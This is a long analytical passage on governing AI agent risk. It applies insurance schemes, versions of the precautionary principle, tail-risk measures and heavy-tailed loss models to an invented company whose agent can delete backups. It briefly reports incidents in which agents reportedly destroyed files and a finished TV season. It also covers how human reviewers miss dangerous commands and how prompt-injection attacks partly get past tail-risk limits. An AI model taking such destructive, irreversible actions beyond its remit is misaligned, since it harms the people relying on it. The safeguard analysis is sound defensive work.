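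Nuclear power shows how far a worst-case loss can exceed the cover available for it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total liability for a US reactor accident to $560m, with $60m from private insurers and $500m from the government. That year, the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case accident would cause $7bn in property damage. The cap would have covered 8% of that, and victims would have borne the rest unless Congress had voted more money. But the industry might not have started without some such limit. Trout and colleagues note that electricity companies refused to invest in reactors until insurance limited their losses.

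Kunreuther and colleagues describe a proposal for sharing catastrophic risks in three layers. The customer pays the first part of a loss, which gives it a reason to prevent small accidents. Insurers pay the next part, and the government covers losses above a set amount, such as $10bn for an earthquake. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, because they think private insurers could manage a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars but not a much larger one.

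A government that covers the top layer still has to decide what to charge for it. When private insurers avoided insuring leaking tanks, US states set up their own funds, paid for by fuel taxes and fees from tank owners. The implied premiums were about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged. We can't tell from the price difference alone whether the insurers were asking far too much or the states far too little.

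Terrorism insurance shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on these layers in advance. Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge, despite the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. After the September 11 attacks, most insurers refused to cover it, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*. Major construction projects stopped and airlines couldn't fly until governments stepped in.

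Congress created a temporary federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 and has renewed it several times. Under the 2019 renewal, the government pays 80% of insured losses from a certified attack above an insurer's deductible, until total insured losses reach $100bn in a year. Beyond that, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything more, so any further compensation for victims would depend on a vote in Congress.

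## When does precaution justify setting likelihood aside?

Environmental regulators also face harms that nobody can price, and some that no payment can undo, such as the extinction of a species. Since the 1980s, many treaties have dealt with such harms through the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. A company could use the principle to justify removing an agent's permission without estimating how often the agent would misuse it. But the principle has many versions, and some require much less than that.

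### Weak and strong versions

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under a rule like this, the invented company can't let its agent keep permission to delete backups merely because nobody has proved that the agent would use it. The company can still decide that the refund check is a better use of the money.

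A strong version of the precautionary principle came from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the US, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wanted whoever proposes a risky activity to bear the burden of proof. Engineers who want the agent to keep its permission would then have to show that this is safe, and a few years without a deletion would prove very little. How much proof is enough therefore matters a lot, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the standard is evidence up to some threshold, not certainty. Having to prove safety also makes vendors study their agents, which they may prefer not to do if an agent counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

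The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, because people have repeatedly used a lack of proof as a reason to wait. For example, regulators disregarded the possible dangers of asbestos until the link to lung disease had been established, and by then it was often too late.

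### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version between these two. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) explains it with one of Gardiner's examples. If you choose A, you either receive $100 or are shot. If you choose B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Nobody can tell you the odds. Most people would presumably choose B, and here the worst-case rule looks sensible.

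Gardiner took from Rawls three conditions for using that rule:

1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the worst-case rule guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, which isn't quite the same as requiring a minimum probability. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a similar principle, counts a threat as plausible if there is a good scientific argument that it could happen, even if it almost certainly won't. The threat from an agent with permission to delete the backups would easily meet this standard.

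### Two agents

The invented company's agent can delete backups. For comparison, suppose a water utility's agent sets the chlorine dose for a city. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a similar example in which a faulty AI system at a wastewater plant releases untreated waste and harms people and marine life.

The company only partly meets the condition about probabilities. Its two engineers disagree about the chance of deletion, but both put it between 0.01% and 0.2% a year. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and concedes that in such cases an unqualified worst-case rule can make people pay to eliminate harms they know are unlikely. The utility knows much less, because its agent is new, attackers may be interested in it, and its effects depend on pumps, sensors and operators that affect one another. An engineer who put the chance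 of a poisoned supply below 0.2% would struggle to defend that figure.

Whether the gains matter depends on the precaution. The company's agent can answer customers without touching the backups, so removing the permission loses almost no useful work. If the budget covers only one safeguard, though, choosing this one means giving up the refund check, which saves $80,000 a year. Doing without the agent altogether would fail this condition at most companies. If the utility's agent saves $1m a year by controlling the dose directly and $800,000 by only advising an operator, the utility can probably do without the other $200,000. But if the dose sometimes has to change within seconds, an operator can't keep up and most of the benefit disappears. A physical limit on the pump might then be better, because the agent could still adjust the dose freely within a safe range.

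The utility case clearly meets the third condition, because thousands of people could fall ill without having agreed to the risk. Whether the company case meets it depends on the company's size. A $50m loss would ruin a company worth $50m, but a company worth $5bn could absorb it.

The minimum that the rule guarantees must also be acceptable. Human operators can get the dose wrong too, so if the utility bans the agent, the worst case may still be a poisoned city. The pump limit guarantees a better minimum because it restricts both people and the agent. Under Gardiner's conditions, the utility therefore has a good reason to install the limit without first agreeing on a probability. The company has a weaker reason to remove the permission, mainly that it would lose little by doing so.

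### What does the precaution cost?

If Gardiner's principle applies only when people give up almost nothing, it is close to trivial, because of course they should pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe. Sunstein takes this objection seriously, since the measures people argue about usually cost a lot.

Sunstein proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophes without usable probabilities, under which regulators might do best to follow the worst-case rule. He treats irreversible harm separately, partly because the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open is valuable when people expect to learn more later.

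Suppose a new permission would be worth $1m a year to a company for five years, but there is a 10% chance that the agent has a flaw and would destroy $20m of records in the first year. Granting the permission now has an expected value of 0.9 × $5m − 0.1 × $20m = $2.5m. If a one-year trial would reveal the flaw, waiting is worth more, at 0.9 × $4m = $3.6m. But if the company could restore the records for $500,000, it should grant the permission now, which would be worth about $4.5m. Expected value alone therefore justifies the extra caution about irreversible harm in this case, and the company doesn't need to set likelihood aside.

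Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, says the worst-case rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may give the same answer as the worst-case rule, because the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance of it matters. In a third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and only the fourth involves no probabilities at all.

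The 2024 paper replaces Gardiner's second condition with a rough comparison between how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what regulators would lose by avoiding it. They can often make this comparison without probabilities. If one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15, the worst-case rule selects the first, but this makes sense only if the step from −5 to −6 is a disaster. At the invented company, removing the permission cuts the worst case by $48m and gives up $80,000 a year, so the comparison favours removal. Giving up an agent that earns $40m a year to avoid the same $50m loss would be much harder to defend.

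Sunstein also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown likelihood. If it spends its money on eliminating even one, it may have none left to address a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. Companies have this problem on a smaller scale, because an inventive security team can always think of another disaster to guard against.

### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues for precaution on the basis of repeated risk. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing, so averages over many rounds are no use to them. Small chances of ruin add up over the rounds until ruin is almost certain, and an agent's chances of harm add up in the same way over many steps. A one-in-10,000 risk of ruin may seem reasonable to take once, but someone who takes it every day for 30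 years has a 67% chance of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". They argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.

The point about repetition is right. A company that approves a risk once usually approves it again the next day, so it should judge the whole series. But the chance of ruin approaches certainty only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 0.2%. Even at a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of ruin takes almost 700 years to reach 50%.

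The argument from infinite harm is weaker. If every option carries a tiny chance of ruin, every option has infinite expected harm, so expected harm can't be used to rank them. This problem is related to the puzzle called Pascal's mugging. Taleb and colleagues avoid it by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from the ordinary variations that life on Earth has survived for three billion years. That is reasonable, but it means that likelihood helps decide which risks count as genuine.

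Taleb and colleagues also limit the precautionary principle to harm that is systemic and irreversible, such as human extinction, and leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They consider even nuclear power mostly a local risk. So the bankruptcy of one company wouldn't qualify, and probably neither would a disaster at one city's waterworks. Harm from an agent that ran the power grids of many countries might qualify, if one fault could bring them all down and the damage spread from there. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can recognise a systemic risk by examining how harm would spread from one part of a system to another, without predicting the particular failure. For an agent, analysts would need to map what it connects to.

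People who use the argument still have to choose their examples carefully. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, and Gardiner also thought these crops were a good case for precaution. Sunstein says this example now looks "badly out of date".

### Steel's proportionality

Steel tries to make precaution usable without turning it into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel starts from a general requirement that scientific uncertainty must not paralyse a decision. People then write a specific rule that names a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. The utility's rule might be that if somebody has shown a realistic way for an agent to make the water unsafe, the utility must put a physical limit on the dose.

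Steel also requires the parts to be in proportion. A rule must not recommend against its own precaution (consistency), and among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the cheapest (efficiency). Suppose contamination sometimes means the city needs an unusually high dose. A fixed limit could then make the water unsafe, so the utility's rule would forbid the limit it requires. A limit that two operators can lift together might pass the consistency test. If it does, and it costs less than doing without the agent, the utility should choose it.

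Steel applies the same test to climate change. Estimates put the cost of an effective carbon tax at 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. That is a large cost but not a catastrophic one, so a rule against catastrophes can recommend the tax without forbidding it.

The reviewer worries that Steel's approach counts the same danger two or three times, because precaution influences the scientists' evidence, the choice of rule and the rule itself. The same could easily happen with agents. If an engineer doubles the estimated chance of deletion to be safe, a manager doubles the estimated loss, and company policy requires benefits of twice the expected harm, the company has added a factor of eight that nobody chose. It would be better to add one margin and write it down. The reviewer also objects that Steel never properly defines "catastrophic" or "irreversible". The company and the utility would have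 to define both terms.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that it gives no guidance. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he describes it as "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each creates some risk.

Withholding an agent can do serious harm. Suppose a hospital has an agent that would prevent ten deaths a year by catching missed diagnoses, but might also cause deaths by corrupting patient records. If the hospital has to prove its choice is safe, it can neither use the agent nor turn it off.

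Defenders answer that hardly anyone holds the version Sunstein attacks. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and acting and not acting rarely cause equal harm. Steel looked at cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had done something mild and easy to reverse, such as putting a warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers had done much more damage.

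That is decent evidence about environmental and health regulation, though it may not carry over to AI. The reply also works better for some agents than for others. Nobody dies because a customer-service agent can't delete backups, so the company can take that precaution without creating a comparable danger. At the hospital, people could die with or without the precaution, so somebody has to estimate how many deaths are possible in each case and how likely they are.

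### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claims to prove that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four assumptions in Peterson's second theorem, which contradict one another:

- **Precaution.** If two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and the chances aren't negligible, people should prefer the act with the lower chance, provided the difference is large enough.
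- **Trade-offs.** Better ordinary outcomes can exactly offset some increase in the chance of catastrophe.
- **Dominance.** People never prefer an act to one that turns out at least as well in every state.
- **Order.** People can rank all the acts consistently.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a stronger result that doesn't assume dominance, only that ordinary benefits can at least make up for some extra risk. Suppose a company gives an agent ten new permissions, one at a time. Each is useful but adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, which starts at 0.10%. The company has decided that differences below 0.05 points are too small to call for precaution, and it judges each permission to be worth the extra risk. It therefore prefers each version of the agent to the one before, and so the last to the first. But the last version's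 risk is 0.20%, which is 0.10 points higher than the first's and enough to call for precaution, so the company must also prefer the first version to the last.

The company could instead ignore any risk below a fixed threshold, such as 0.1% a year. Stefánsson shows that this avoids the circle but means nobody can assess risks one at a time. Twenty agents with independent annual risks of 0.09% would all fall below the threshold, although together they have a 1.8% chance a year of at least one catastrophe.

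Boyer-Kassem rejects three parts of Peterson's argument. Peterson assumes that people can list every possible outcome, while precaution may matter most when they can't. He also assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a higher risk of catastrophe, which many supporters of precaution deny. And his version of precaution considers only the most likely catastrophe from each act. Stefánsson accepts that the results don't cover situations where people can't even say which outcomes are more likely, but answers that a general principle already has a problem if it fails in simple cases with one possible catastrophe. Stefánsson finds refusing every trade-off too implausible to discuss seriously.

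Some philosophers refuse them, at least in a formal model. In *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, Bartha and DesRoches (2021) rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, so ordinary benefits count only when the options do equally well at avoiding catastrophe. This avoids the circle. But if deletion counted as a catastrophe, the invented company would have to give priority to preventing it, however unlikely it was, just as under the worst-case rule.

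Precaution can still be useful to a company that accepts trade-offs, but Peterson's theorem shows where a vague policy will fail. The company should compare each new version of an agent with both the original and last month's version, and set one limit for all its agents combined. Both steps require at least rough likelihoods.

### Safeguards with risks of their own

A precaution can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Human approval is the most familiar example, because people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Suppose a reviewer who sees ten high-impact requests a day misses 5% of the bad ones. To be more careful, the company starts sending the reviewer every request, 200 a day. The reviewer now misses 60% of the bad ones, so 12 times as many of the worst actions get through. (These percentages are invented, but a company could measure its own by slipping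 in harmful test requests.) Kolt and colleagues expect manual oversight to be ineffective at large scale, and think automated checks may become necessary despite their own risks.

Other safeguards have less obvious drawbacks. A second copy of the company's data protects against deletion but gives thieves another place to steal it from. An emergency stop on an agent balancing a power grid could cause a blackout unless something else takes over immediately. If approval is too slow, employees may give the agent a broader access token so that it no longer needs approval.

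Removing an unused permission creates hardly any new risk, so this is not a general argument against safeguards. But an approval step changes how people behave, which makes its benefits harder to predict. Under Steel's consistency test, a company must be as suspicious of the precaution as of the agent. The company therefore cannot set likelihood aside for the agent's failures while assuming that the reviewer never fails.

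### When delay is expensive

Kolt and colleagues argue that precaution can sometimes survive a cost-benefit analysis, though critics often say it can't. Their reason is that the harm from waiting may multiply, while the burdens of acting early only add up. They compare this to a pandemic, when border closures work best before anyone has complete information and may be pointless later.

Suppose a company gets a warning that a fault is spreading between its customers' agents. If the warning is real, one system is already affected, the number of affected systems doubles every hour, and each one costs $10,000. Pausing the agents stops the spread but costs $50,000 an hour, whether or not the warning is real. The company can pause the agents while it investigates or let them run until it is sure.

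| Length of investigation | Cost of pausing | Harm without a pause, if the fault is real | Pausing is cheaper if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $250,000 | $320,000 | 81% |
| 10 hours | $500,000 | $10.2m | 4.9% |
| 15 hours | $750,000 | $328m | 0.23% |

If the investigation will take five hours, the company needs to be fairly confident that the fault is real before it pauses anything. Almost any credible warning is enough if the investigation will take 15 hours, so two engineers who put the chance of a fault at 1% and 50% can agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the chance. Likelihood still matters in principle, but the company no longer needs a good estimate of it.

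If the fault reached only one more system each hour, pausing would cost more than it saved even if the company were certain that the fault was real. A fault also stops doubling once it has reached every connected system, so the last figure in the table assumes more than 32,000 connected systems. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat the degree of connection as central, and they leave for future work how fast harm spreads in particular settings. They suggest that regulators could meanwhile act on interim test results, for example by requiring extra guardrails when those results reveal a dangerous capability.

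The harm from deleting one company's backups doesn't spread like this. If the yearly chance of deletion is 0.1%, each week the invented company spends improving its estimate costs it about $1,000 in expected harm.

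## Can detection and recovery replace prevention when harm is irreversible?

The hypothetical company could let its agent keep permission to delete backups and rely on catching a bad deletion in time (detection) or undoing it afterwards (recovery), rather than making it impossible (prevention). Nagaraj and Lee offer a proof that detection and recovery can't be enough when harm is irreversible. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on one assumption.

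Their first chapter covers a single agent. It uses the familiar formula for expected harm, the probability of a harmful action times severity times reach, but has the company set a limit for each kind of harm rather than minimise expected harm. Safeguards must keep expected shortfall (here, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions) below each limit, and keep the chance of an irreversible catastrophe in any session below a fixed value. The company then buys the cheapest combination of safeguards that meets every limit.

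### Why not hold money in reserve?

A bank covers expected loan losses with the interest it charges, and holds capital in case losses are worse. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why a company can't do the same for its agents.

- **No common unit.** One session might leak customer records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation, and they see no defensible exchange rate between these harms.
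- **No interchangeable safeguards.** A company can't spend hours of review as backups. Nor does each unit of review remove the same amount of harm. In their simulation, the first units lowered a measure of severe losses by about $4,056 each and the last by only $589.
- **No way back.** Money can make up for a financial loss, but it can't make a thief forget a dataset.

The last reason is the strongest, but it doesn't fit their main example. The catastrophe in their simulation is an unrecoverable payment, typically about $80,000. A reserve could cover that loss, just as bank capital covers loans that are never repaid. The argument works much better for a data leak or a poisoned water supply. A company that pays for a leak filter instead of a check on refunds has already set an exchange rate between those harms, even if it never wrote the rate down.

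### Half a million simulated sessions

Nagaraj and Lee used invented parameters to simulate 500,000 sessions in which a customer-service agent takes 12 important steps. In the 3% of sessions with an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the harm falls from 85% to 25%, and reach grows 2.5-fold.

In this simulation, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the true mean was $1,775. One session in 1,000 lost more than $373,000, which is 210 times the mean. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% were under attack, and they included about a third of all attacked sessions.

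Whether review and recovery are enough also depends on how risk is measured. Without safeguards, the loss that only one session in 100 exceeds (the 99% value at risk) is about $17,000, and enough review and recovery bring it below the company's $2,500 limit. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst sessions, starts at about $166,000 and never falls below the limit. Value at risk can leave out the irreversible payments because they happen in fewer than one session in 100.

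The simulation shows that a single cause can lead to small losses in many sessions and disastrous losses in a few. It can't measure how common such attacks are or how much they cost real companies.

### Deriving the floor

Let θ be the smallest loss an irreversible event can cause, p the probability of such an event in a session, and 1 − τ the share of sessions counted as the worst, so τ is 0.99 for the worst 1%. Suppose that review and recovery work perfectly on every other kind of harm, so the only remaining losses come from irreversible events.

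If p is less than 1 − τ, every session with an irreversible event falls within the worst 1%. These sessions make up a share p/(1 − τ) of that group and cost at least θ each, while the others cost nothing. The average is therefore at least θp/(1 − τ). If p is 1 − τ or more, irreversible events fill the whole group and the average is at least θ. Together,

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}

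Nagaraj and Lee set θ at $50,000. The highest value of p among the attack scenarios they tested is about 0.0059. About 59% of the worst sessions therefore include an irreversible event, which puts the floor at about $29,700, nearly 12 times the $2,500 limit. The simulated figure is higher, about $148,000, because most of the events cost well over $50,000. If review and recovery have no effect on these events, the company has to prevent them, and it can find this out before building anything.

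The floor still depends on p. If an irreversible event happened once in a million sessions, the floor would be $5, and the theorem would give no reason for prevention. When p is below 1%, the floor is 100 times θp, the minimum expected harm from these events. A $2,500 limit on expected shortfall therefore caps their expected harm at $25 a session, so the tail limit is much closer to the expected-harm rule here than it looks.

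### Can review stop the irreversible action?

The proof assumes that detection and recovery can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Given that, prevention is the only safeguard left that could help, so the conclusion nearly follows from the assumption, and the mathematics adds the size of the floor.

It is reasonable to assume that monitoring comes too late to prevent irreversible harm if it starts after the action. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged case in which the coding agent Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at more than 450 files a second, and hardly anyone could step in that fast. But a person or program that checks a payment before it goes out can stop it.

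In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, review lowers the chance of a catastrophe to about 0.00066 per session. The simulation's parameters imply a chance of about 0.003 without review, so review prevents nearly four in five catastrophes. That still leaves about 660 irreversible events per million sessions. The company's separate limit of one catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 of them, so a limit that sounds strict for one session can permit a great deal of harm across a busy service.

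At $50,000 or more each, 660 events cost at least $33m, or $33 a session. A company guided only by expected harm would therefore pay for prevention that cost less than $33 a session, as would one guided by worst-case harm.

Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review stops a share q of the irreversible actions, the floor falls to (1 − q) times its original value. A test by Anthropic gives a rough idea of q. According to Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands from a coding agent, while an automated classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053.

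| Review | Share stopped | Floor on expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $29,700 |
| Human testers | 13.6% | $25,700 |
| Classifier | 89% | $3,300 |
| Needed to meet the limit | 91.6% | $2,500 |

The classifier comes close, but if we start from the simulated $148,000 instead of the floor, review has to stop 98.3% of the actions. The classifier's rates come from coding commands, and a classifier might do better or worse on payments.

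The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Together with the test, this suggests that many people approve prompts without checking them, though the 97% figure alone doesn't show carelessness because most of those prompts are probably for safe commands.

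Prevention doesn't have to be complete in Nagaraj and Lee's model either, since the cheapest solution makes about 99% of the catastrophic class impossible. A permission boundary that removes 99% of this harm reduces expected shortfall exactly as much as a reviewer who stops 99% of it. The case for prevention is that its 99% is easier to rely on, because a reviewer can get tired or be persuaded by an attacker. Permission boundaries can still have gaps, though, as the access token at PocketOS showed.

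### Making the harm reversible

A company can also make the harm reversible, so that the theorem no longer applies. If the invented company's cloud provider kept deleted backups for 30 days, the agent could still delete them, but somebody would have that long to notice and restore them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded its earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup can satisfy all three for a private file, but not for a leak, because an outsider already has the data.

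They rated 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions for editing files or sending messages, and judged 333 to have no lasting effect and 115 to have irreversible effects. These ratings are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals and 67 put the action in a class that was harder to undo.

Undoing an action can cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague made further changes, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit when the colleague had changed a separate paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, merging left the file as it was for a person to sort out. The invented company would face this problem on a larger scale if it restored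 a week-old backup and lost a week of orders.

Researchers have also paid little attention to how to recover from agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's decisions or their effects. Methods for undoing outside effects, such as a payment, were rarer still. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to the production server reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work with no working way to restore it. A tested backup that the agent couldn't reach would probably have limited the harm to a delay.

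Recovery can replace prevention for many deletions if the company sets it up in advance and tests it, but it can't replace prevention for disclosures.

### The best average within a limit

Expected shortfall is also a compromise between the expected-harm rule and the worst-case rule. A company's average loss over all years is its expected harm. If the company averages over only the worst years, the result approaches the worst case as it includes fewer of them. The table below shows these averages for the invented company, assuming that refund losses are the same every year and that a leak and a deletion never happen in the same year.

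| Safeguard | All years | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund check | $0.11m | $0.92m | $6.8m | $50m |
| Leak filter | $0.17m | $0.80m | $6.9m | $50m |
| Permission removal | $0.14m | $0.50m | $2.1m | $2.1m |

The refund check is best only in the first column, but the company doesn't have to minimise any of the others. It can set a limit on one of them, as under Hodges and Lehmann's rule, and choose the safeguard with the best average among those that meet it. With a limit of $5m for the worst 1% of years, only the permission removal qualifies. With a limit of $7m, all three qualify and the company buys the refund check.

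Unlike the pure worst-case rule, this compromise doesn't make the company pay to eliminate a one-in-a-billion deletion, because an event that rare hardly changes the average of the worst 1%. But the company still needs to know roughly how likely the deletion is. Under the $5m limit, it switches from the refund check to removing the permission when the yearly chance of deletion passes about 0.06%, or once in 1,600 years. Nobody can directly measure whether the chance is above that threshold, or above the original break-even of once in 625 years.

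Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes the same kind of rule for AI systems that act. The company simulates several policies (ways for the system to choose its actions). It rejects any policy that breaks a constraint too often or has too high an expected shortfall, then picks the remaining one with the highest average benefit. If no policy passes, the system refers the decision to a person or does nothing.

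Duffey's worked example compares a bold policy with a cautious one over 20 steps. At each step there is a 2% chance that conditions turn bad and stay bad. In good conditions the bold policy earns 1.2 a step and the cautious one earns 1. In bad conditions both lose 2 a step, and the bold policy also loses 10 when conditions turn bad.

| | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 8.75 | 8.87 |
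| Chance of a total of −40 or worse | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 47.4 | 37.6 |

Duffey writes that limits like these can reverse the choice a company would make from averages alone. But the paper gives no figures that show a reversal. In this example, the cautious policy already has the higher average, so a company would choose it under either method.

Reducing the bold policy's extra loss slightly, from 10 to 9, raises its average to about 9.13, above the cautious policy's 8.86, but its chance of a total of −40 or worse is still 5.9%. A 5% limit on that chance now rules out the policy with the better average, so the company gives up about 3% of its average benefit to make very large losses less likely.

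The answer depends heavily on where the company sets the limit. At 6% the bold policy passes and wins, and at 1% neither policy passes. Duffey accepts that small changes in a limit can have large effects, and leaves the institution to set the limits. The company also gets no credit for reducing tail risk below the limit, which seems wrong if a little more money would reduce it much further.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tried a tail limit on working agents. Each task starts with a risk budget. Before each step, the system samples several possible results, scores the risk of each, and averages the worst scores. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and looks for another. After a few failures, it stops the task.

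Across four models, this cut the success rate of attacks in the user's own instructions from 77% to 45%, and the success rate of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 49% to 30%. The agents also did slightly better on ordinary tasks. The drop in successful attacks is a useful reduction in expected harm, but a company couldn't safely let an agent take irreversible actions if 30% of attacks still worked.

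Pan and colleagues also tested a version that used the average of the scores instead of the worst ones. With GPT-5.2, 78% of the direct attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 48% under the tail limit. However, only 70% succeeded with no defence, so something else may have gone wrong in the averaging version.

### What prevention costs

Any of these limits can block useful work. Pan and colleagues found that a tighter budget stopped more harmful steps but also rejected more harmless ones.

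In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter rule that blocks any change to data unless their system finds a good enough way to undo it. They ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. The worst result was on retail tasks, where one stronger model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

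A plausible explanation is that weak agents make many wrong changes, so blocking those changes helps, while strong agents mostly make changes the customer wants. If so, blanket blocking will reduce task scores more as agents improve. Kang and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and part of the pattern is an artefact of comparing each model's change in score with its starting score. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, so a lower score might still be worth accepting.

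Asking for approval instead of blocking preserves more of the agent's usefulness but takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that their rules would have interrupted someone 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default. It also reports that, among business customers, users of automated review submit about 25% more code changes, but the most productive developers may simply have been the most likely to turn it on.

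A sandbox restricts an agent's environment by isolating its tools from everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Removing the unused permission to delete backups avoids nearly all of these problems, but prevention is harder when the agent's job requires an irreversible action, such as paying suppliers money that it might not be able to recover.

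The company can still cap the size of each payment. With Nagaraj and Lee's figures, a cap of about $4,200 would keep the expected shortfall from irreversible payments within the $2,500 limit, even if review never stopped any of them. Nagaraj and Lee would probably count a cap as prevention, since it makes larger payments impossible, but the agent could still pay most bills. The company would also need to cap the total for each session, or an attacker could split one large payment into many small ones.

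## What becomes of each rule when the worst case has no known bound?

A payment cap works because the company knows the most that a payment can cost. Some permissions have no such maximum. Suppose the invented company also lets its agent write software updates and install them on customers' systems. A bad update might break one website for an hour, or the damage might spread to the customers' own customers and beyond. The company can't lose more than it owns, but other people can go on losing money after it is bankrupt, so the figures below for updates count everybody's losses.

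If the greatest possible loss is unlimited whichever safeguard the company buys, the worst-case rule ranks every safeguard equally, and no higher than doing nothing. The expected-harm rule can still compare them, but only if the probability of a loss falls fast enough with its size to keep the expected harm finite.

### Losses without an average

Statisticians often use a Pareto distribution for losses with rare, enormous extremes. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

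(m/x)ᵅ

The lower the exponent α, the more common large losses are. The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. Here is the average cost of a bad update if the smallest one costs $1m:

| Exponent | Chance of a loss above $1bn | Average with no cap | Average with losses capped at $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.003% | $3m | $2.9m |
| 1.1 | 0.05% | $11m | $6.0m |
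| 1 | 0.1% | Infinite | $7.9m |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | Infinite | $62m |

When the exponent is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. Losses between $1m and $10m add $2.3m to the average, losses between $10m and $100m add another $2.3m, and so on without end.

Past losses give little warning of this. With an exponent of 1, the average over 100 bad updates would typically be about $6m, which looks usable, but over 10,000 it would be about $11m and still rising. The exponent is also hard to estimate. After 100 bad updates, an estimate of 1.1 would be uncertain by about 0.2 either way, a range that includes both a $4m average and an infinite one.

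The company can make the average loss finite by limiting the agent's permissions. Suppose the agent can install an update on only 1,000 systems before a person approves the next batch, each system has at most $1m at stake, and a fault can't spread from one system to another. The loss then can't exceed $1bn. If the exponent is 1 and the yearly chance of a bad update is 1%, expected harm is about $79,000 a year, which the company can compare with its refund losses. The worst-case rule can also rank options again, since a batch of 100 systems has a lower maximum loss than a batch of 1,000.

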